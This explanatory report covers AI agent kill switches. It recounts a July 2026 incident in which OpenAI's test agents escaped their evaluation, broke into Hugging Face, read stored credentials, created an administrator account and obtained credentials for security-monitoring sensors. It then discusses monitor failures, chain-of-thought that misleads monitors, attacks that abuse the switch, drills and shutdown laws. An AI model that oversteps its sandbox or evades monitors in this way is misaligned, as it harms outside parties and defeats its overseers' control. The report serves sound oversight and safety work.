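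## Who pulls the switch in time, and how is it tested?

A hard budget ends a run even if nobody notices a problem, while a kill switch usually works only after a person or a monitoring program detects one and triggers the switch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the intruders were its own agents.

### Nine days in July

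The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it |
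| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. It resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
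| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC concerns activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. CTech, relaying Reuters, reports that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

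Hugging Face controlled its own servers and credentials, so it could end the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, but it couldn't end the agents' runs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own network for almost six more days.

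The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Language models that sort the company's security signals flagged it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the attack ended two days after it was detected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, so an operator who relies on a person to press the switch needs someone on call on weekends.

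### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Parnes considers it easier to stop an agent than to know in time which one to stop and to prove afterwards what it did.

The days between 13 and 19 July support this view. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any moment, but nobody there knew they were connected to the intrusion. The events of 27 June fit it less well, because staff had traced the suspicious activity to the right evaluation and let it continue. An internal team had also seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the messages.

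On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping every active ExploitGym run, so it didn't need to identify the individual agents. This was acceptable because tests can be delayed. A broad stop can work when nobody knows which agent is at fault, but it is more disruptive if the agents are serving customers.

Even a broad stop needs a complete list of what is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the suspect family of models was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and stopped that too. A firm that looks only for busy agents could easily miss one like this.

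In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that companies record all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each one an identity whose access they can revoke. JetStream Security sells a kill switch based on similar records, which link each action to an agent and a responsible owner, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the software vendor WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders were confident of finding rogue agents, but only 26% expected to be able to gauge the effects within minutes.

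### OpenAI's alert-and-pause procedure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company now plans to respond. Monitoring models read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

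A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. An agent that makes a call every three seconds would make 1,200 calls in that time. The agents in the July attack averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour.

The most useful part of the new procedure is that staff must pause a run if they are unsure. In June, the on-call team let the run continue because it saw no need to stop it. Had the new rule applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff who remained unsure would have paused the runs by 12:33. In fact, nobody began stopping the agents until 17:37, after they had read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. This comparison assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe and that staff had a quick way to halt the runs.

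OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time, and on tools that halt runs by agent, workload or type of test. It says it aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside body has confirmed this. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so they should do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one. A page would have helped only if it had led to a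 stop, which the June alert did not.

The 30-minute clock doesn't start if the monitor misses an attack. According to Axios, Anthropic put 40 specially designed simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught eight in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten.

Another weakness of reading the chain of thought is that the text doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI knows of this risk and has designed its training to reduce it. The new controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

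### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Automatic shutdown keeps a dangerous run from continuing while staff investigate. But it also stops a harmless run whenever the monitor raises a false alarm, and there are far more harmless runs than dangerous ones.

Take a company with 10,000 agent runs a day, one of them dangerous. Its monitor catches every dangerous run and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That 1% comes to about 100 runs, so the company stops about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one. In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

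*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Here, *p* is 0.0001, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0.01, so about 1% of alarms are real.

If the monitor caught only half of the dangerous runs, the company would stop 200 harmless runs for each dangerous one it caught. If only one run a month were dangerous, staff would see about 3,000 false alarms between real ones and could easily start dismissing alarms. To get one false alarm for each real one at the original rate of dangerous runs, the company would need a monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless run in 10,000.

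The cost of these false alarms depends on how the company responds. Assume that ending a harmless run wastes $5 of model use and half an hour of someone's time at $30 an hour, for a total of $20. Checking an alarm takes a security analyst ten minutes at $60 an hour, or $10.

| Response to an alarm | Effect on the 100 harmless runs | Daily cost | Danger that remains after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
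| End the run | All 100 end | $2,000 | None from that run |
| Pause it until an analyst has checked | All 100 wait, then resume | $1,000 | The analyst may wrongly clear a dangerous run |
| Block payments but let the rest continue | 20 need a payment made by hand | $300 | The run can do anything except pay |
| Pause it for a second automatic check, then ask an analyst if needed | All 100 wait briefly, and 5 go to the analyst | $50 | Either check may wrongly clear a dangerous run |

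Pausing halves the cost but creates almost 17 hours of checking a day, more than two analysts can do in eight-hour shifts. The pause itself does little harm to most runs. Each starts late and may lose its cached prompt, which would add about 48 cents for a 100,000-token prompt at the Opus 5.5 prices. The delay matters more if the agent is repairing a service that customers are waiting for.

The company could pause the run as soon as the alarm goes off and let an analyst lift the pause. Under OpenAI's present rule, the run continues while staff investigate. If the check takes ten minutes and the agent makes a call every three seconds, pausing first prevents up to 200 calls by a dangerous agent.

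Blocking only payments is less disruptive because most runs can finish without making any. The table assumes that 20 of the 100 flagged runs had payments to make and that the bookkeeper spends half an hour on each. A payment block works well when the alarm concerns payments, but it would not stop an agent from copying customer records.

The second automatic check in the table is a hypothetical monitor that clears 95% of harmless runs and confirms 90% of dangerous ones. The table leaves out the cost of running it. Compared with having an analyst check every alarm, the monitor saves the company $950 a day but lets through one more dangerous run every ten days. If the analyst makes no mistakes, the saving is worthwhile only when a dangerous run does less than $9,500 of damage on average. The monitor may therefore suit an agent with a small payment limit, but is unlikely to suit one that could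 break into another company.

These figures also hold only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both read the agent's reasoning, one misleading sentence can cause both to make the same error. A second monitor that checks the ledger or the network traffic is less likely to repeat the first one's error.

Some alarms don't need this calculation because they depend on a simple fact. If the agent tries to pay a bank account that isn't on the approved supplier list, the gateway can refuse the payment at once and page the bookkeeper. Automatic action makes most sense when a few seconds matter and a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. A person can then decide whether to end the run.

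### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it?

A person who sees an agent doing damage shouldn't have to find a manager before stopping it. At the invoice firm, anyone who works with the agent could be allowed to pause a single run, since a mistaken pause would waste only a few minutes. The bookkeeper or her deputy could decide whether to stop the agent everywhere. Stopping all of an accounting company's agents would disrupt every client, so the company might reserve that power for a few people on call. Requiring two of them to agree would prevent some mistakes but delay the stop if one didn't answer.

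The person who decides whether to stop a run also shouldn't lose anything by stopping it. A team that has waited weeks for a test result has a reason to read an ambiguous alert as harmless.

When a company buys an agent as part of other business software, both the supplier and the customer may be able to stop it. IT Brew asks which of them gets to do so. The contract should specify this, because the supplier may see an attack that the customer can't, while only the customer knows that the agent is halfway through running payroll.

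OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also wants to assign decisions about isolating systems and notifying outsiders. It doesn't say which roles will make these decisions.

Restarting needs more caution than stopping. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff dealt with the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI acknowledges that it hadn't yet understood what the agents' earlier behaviour meant for containment. An analyst can reasonably release a single run after a false alarm, but after a real one, whoever approves the restart should first be able to explain what the agent was doing and why it can't do the same thing another way.

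### Turning the switch against its owner

Anyone who can stop all of a company's agents can also halt its business. A dismissed employee might do it with a password that still works, or a criminal might stop the agents and demand money to restart them.

An outsider can set off an automatic trigger without a password, just as a line in an invoice telling an agent to halt could stop an agent that obeyed it. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice containing a suspicious phrase to each of the accounting company's forty agents. If a single alarm stopped every agent, one invoice would be enough to halt them all. If each alarm paused only the run that raised it, the attacker would still create almost seven hours of checking for one analyst. The company can reduce the harm by setting the suspicious invoice aside and letting the agent continue with the others.

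An attacker could defeat a cap on automatic stops per hour by using it up with false alarms and then starting the real attack. Once the company reaches the cap, further alarms should still pause the most dangerous actions and page a person. The company can limit the damage from a stolen password by requiring a separate login device for the widest stops and alerting several people whenever someone orders one.

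The agents may also get hold of the controls. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. The credentials for the alarm therefore need the same protection as those for the stop flag.

An overcautious operator can do similar harm without meaning to. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that withdrawing a whole model could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, argues for revoking one agent's access to one system instead. Companies that sell such tools gain from this advice, but the false-alarm figures support it, because the agents would get little done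 if each of the 100 daily false alarms stopped them all.

### How to run a drill

An operator can test its kill switch, and the people who use it, by staging an emergency. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The operator tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It should test the agents as a group, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part together in the July attack.

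In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests having a test agent make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued update and an unsent notice. An employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks each connected system, since a green light on a dashboard doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

The accounting company could combine these ideas in a drill. It would set up copies of the ledger, the mail system and the bank connection, and let forty agents work there with their usual sub-agents and scheduled jobs. At a time that only the drill leader knows, one agent would begin paying invoices twice. The staff on duty would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and order the stop. The leader would then take four measurements.

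| What to measure | Where to look | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last action | The records of the ledger, bank and mail copies | 5 seconds |
| Surviving processes | Every machine, and the model provider's usage records | None after 60 seconds |
| Usable credentials | Each service, by trying every credential the agents had | None after 60 seconds |
| Restarted jobs | Queues and schedulers, until the next morning's jobs are due | None |

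The pass marks are examples. Five seconds allows for calls already in flight, which take about two seconds, and 60 seconds matches the lease described earlier. The last measurement runs until the next day because a check at midnight would miss a reminder scheduled for seven in the morning.

The leader should also note when the fault began, when the alarm sounded and when someone gave the order to stop. Suppose the double payments begin at 10:00, the alarm sounds at 10:12, the bookkeeper orders the stop at 10:31, and the bank copy accepts its last payment two seconds later. A faster switch could save at most two seconds of those 31 minutes. A better monitor could save up to 12 minutes, and a clearer rule on when to stop could save up to 19. On 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stop, so faster investigation and decision-making could have saved the most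 time.

Staff should also run the drill at night and at weekends, with the usual decision-maker unavailable. In other drills, they can take the flag's database offline or cut the connection to one machine.

The test copies must be separate from live systems. According to TechRadar's opinion piece, Anthropic told some of its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they reached live systems. Before the accounting company stages any double payments, it should confirm that nothing in the drill can reach the real bank.

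A single successful drill is weak evidence of how often the switch would fail. If twelve monthly drills all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. An automatic test every night for a year, with no failures, would lower that limit to 0.8%. The nightly test can check only the machinery, though, so the company still needs occasional drills with people.

No operator seems to have published measured results from a drill of this kind with a working group of agents. Public exercises mostly test how people respond. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation in which the US cybersecurity agency and private companies practised sharing information during an attack on an AI-enabled system. In-Q-Tel, an investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs similar tabletop exercises, and its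 *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. Discussion exercises can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop, but they can't reveal that a credential still works afterwards, so a firm buying a kill switch should ask the seller to run a live drill on the firm's own agents, with an outside evaluator taking the measurements.

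## What do laws and official rules require?

US stockbrokers have had to put automatic limits on their orders since 2011. This rule is the closest legal model for agent budgets, because faulty trading software, like a faulty agent, can do great damage before anyone notices.

### The market access rule

In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC enforcement order against a broker that broke the rule, explains its requirements. A broker's systems must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal size. The broker must review these controls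 at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

Paragraph (d) of the rule puts the limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets another registered broker take over some checks. Customers who trade through the broker's connection therefore can't loosen the limits on their own orders, just as an agent behind a gateway can't raise its own budget.

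### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

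Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

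Knight had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. On average that morning, Knight's positions grew by $2 million in less than a second. The main monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, so it depended on someone who knew the limits to be watching.

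Staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What carries over to agents

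Knight checked orders earlier in its systems, but the fault arose in the router, after those checks. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check immediately before orders left for the market, which is the equivalent of having none at an agent's gateway.

The law firm WilmerHale also concludes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers need controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders that leave a router with those that entered it. The invoice firm could likewise compare the number of ledger entries with the number of invoices, and stop the run when the entries exceed forty.

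Other parts of the rule are harder to apply to AI agents. A share order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can calculate its exposure before sending it, but no comparable figure measures the harm from a deleted file or a confidential email. Orders also reach an exchange through a limited number of regulated brokers, whereas an agent can act through thousands of services, with no single point under a regulator's supervision that all of its actions must pass through.

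Knight also shows the limits of a legal duty. The rule had applied for about a year when the router failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, and hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down AI models, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule.

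Each company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- Stop the model from producing output.
- End users' access to it.
- Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
- Shut the system down.

The third ability comes closest to stopping one agent, but only at the provider. The bill would impose no duty on the invoice firm.

The Secretary could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes a loss of control, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's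 *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, because the bill gives the department no direct access to company servers.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At $20 million a day, the fines would equal a year's revenue after 25 days for a company that just met the revenue threshold, but only after almost seven years for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so the deterrent is much weaker for the largest developers.

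It's uncertain whether the bill would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the whole evaluation fell under it.

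The bill also doesn't require the switch to be out of the model's reach. A company could argue that it had the required ability even if its agents held credentials that could disable the switch. The bill doesn't require a spending limit or a shutdown drill either. Officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to publish standards for shutting models down. These could cover the switch's placement and testing, but following them would be voluntary.

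### The Senate bill and California's proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, which required every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

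Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to advance. In the autumn, IT Brew still described both the House and Senate bills as proposals. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order didn't require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to keep the ability to carry out a full shutdown.

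The resulting report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu's coverage, adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passes. Unlike the House bill, this proposal would allow an order before an incident occurs.

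California's report also goes further on testing. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) calls the shutdown procedures "verified". A demonstration could reveal that a documented switch doesn't work, particularly if an independent auditor chose the time and measured the result.

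These recommendations have no legal force. From 7 December 2026, California legislators can introduce bills to enact them, and any that pass will probably go to Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act has rules on stopping high-risk AI systems, but they don't apply yet. The Act treats certain uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, regardless of how much the model cost to develop. An agent that sorts invoices would probably not be covered, but one that ranks job applicants would be, even if a small firm had built it on a cheap model.

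Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This resembles the category 1 stop described earlier. The designer has to decide in advance what a safe state is, including, for example, what happens to the remaining applicants if an agent is stopped after sending rejections to half the people on a list.

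A button that only adds the word "stop" to the prompt would be hard to reconcile with this wording. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a separate channel or forbid the system from having access to its own controls. It doesn't require a budget either. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, but it doesn't prescribe a test of the stop procedure.

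The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Stop outside the model's reach | Budget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
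| US market access rule | In force for brokers | Broker controls the limits and applies them before each order | Credit and capital limits | Yearly review and certification |
| House bill | Proposed | Not specified | None, though officials may consider slowing a model down | Check after a shutdown order |
| Senate bill | Proposed | Switch required, placement not reported | None reported | None reported |
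| California report | Recommendations only | Placement not reported | None reported for agent runs | Developers must demonstrate a shutdown |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 at the earliest | Not specified | None | General testing before sale |

The NCSC's advice on cutting an agent's access to its network and model is more specific than any of the four AI texts in the table, but it isn't binding.

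### When the US government blocked a model

Even without a kill switch law, the US government has already restricted access to AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which usually keep technology from foreign rivals, to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill's House sponsors said this was because the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had very advanced hacking abilities.

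The department was therefore acting on concerns about what the models could do, not stopping an agent that had escaped control. Still, the case shows that officials can interrupt access to a model if its provider controls the servers it runs on and obeys the order. It also weakens the claim that the government needs a new law before it can act. The House bill would add rules on when officials may act, a requirement that companies notify affected users where practical, and a way to appeal.

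### The case for a mandatory switch

Congressman Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, so companies need a way to stop it and the government needs clear authority to order them to do so. His office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that a person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony.

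Knight's failure also supports a mandate because it harmed outsiders. Its trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A company deciding how much to spend on a switch may count only its own losses. This argument is strong for agents that can break into other people's systems but much weaker for budgets, because a firm that sets no spending cap usually pays the bill itself.

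Critics doubt that a government order would come in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports him, because nobody knew which company to send an order to until a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. California's report would cut the state's deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but a faster deadline wouldn't have helped, because a company can't report agents it hasn't yet identified as its own.

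This objection applies to the power to order a shutdown. The duty to keep a working switch could still help, because the company's own staff can use it without waiting for an official.

The bill is probably not a "knee-jerk reaction" to one incident, a concern Reason also raises, because the draft is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Thierer's warning about a "false baseline of safety" is more persuasive. He expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum, much as Knight's staff listed the controls they had and concluded they were enough. Requiring a demonstration would make this less likely than requiring a document.

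### Disruption, copies and authority

The House bill's revenue threshold would exempt the maker of a small prescription tool, which addresses part of Paul's objection. But the tool would still fail if it relied on a model that officials had shut down. The bill tells the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and a different model may need different limits, so a hospital would need to test its backup before an emergency.

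A shutdown mandate for developers has little effect on copies of their models that other people run. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. The House bill requires a company to be able to shut down its own systems, but the company can't recall files that others have downloaded. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. The chip licences described earlier are one proposal for stopping copies that the developer doesn't control.

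The three American proposals also differ on who decides. Kennedy's would leave the choice to companies, the House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security overrule them, and California's would let state officials act when a company refuses. If the House and California proposals both became law, an operator could face conflicting orders.

A mistaken order could be slow to undo. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. In California, a developer could ask a court to suspend the order temporarily. The House bill gives customers such as the invoice firm no appeal of their own.

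Thierer considers the power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The bill's wording gives some grounds for concern. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the provider's terms of service, which covers far more than catastrophes. The Secretary could order such suspensions only after a covered incident and in proportion to it, but would also decide whether an incident had occurred.
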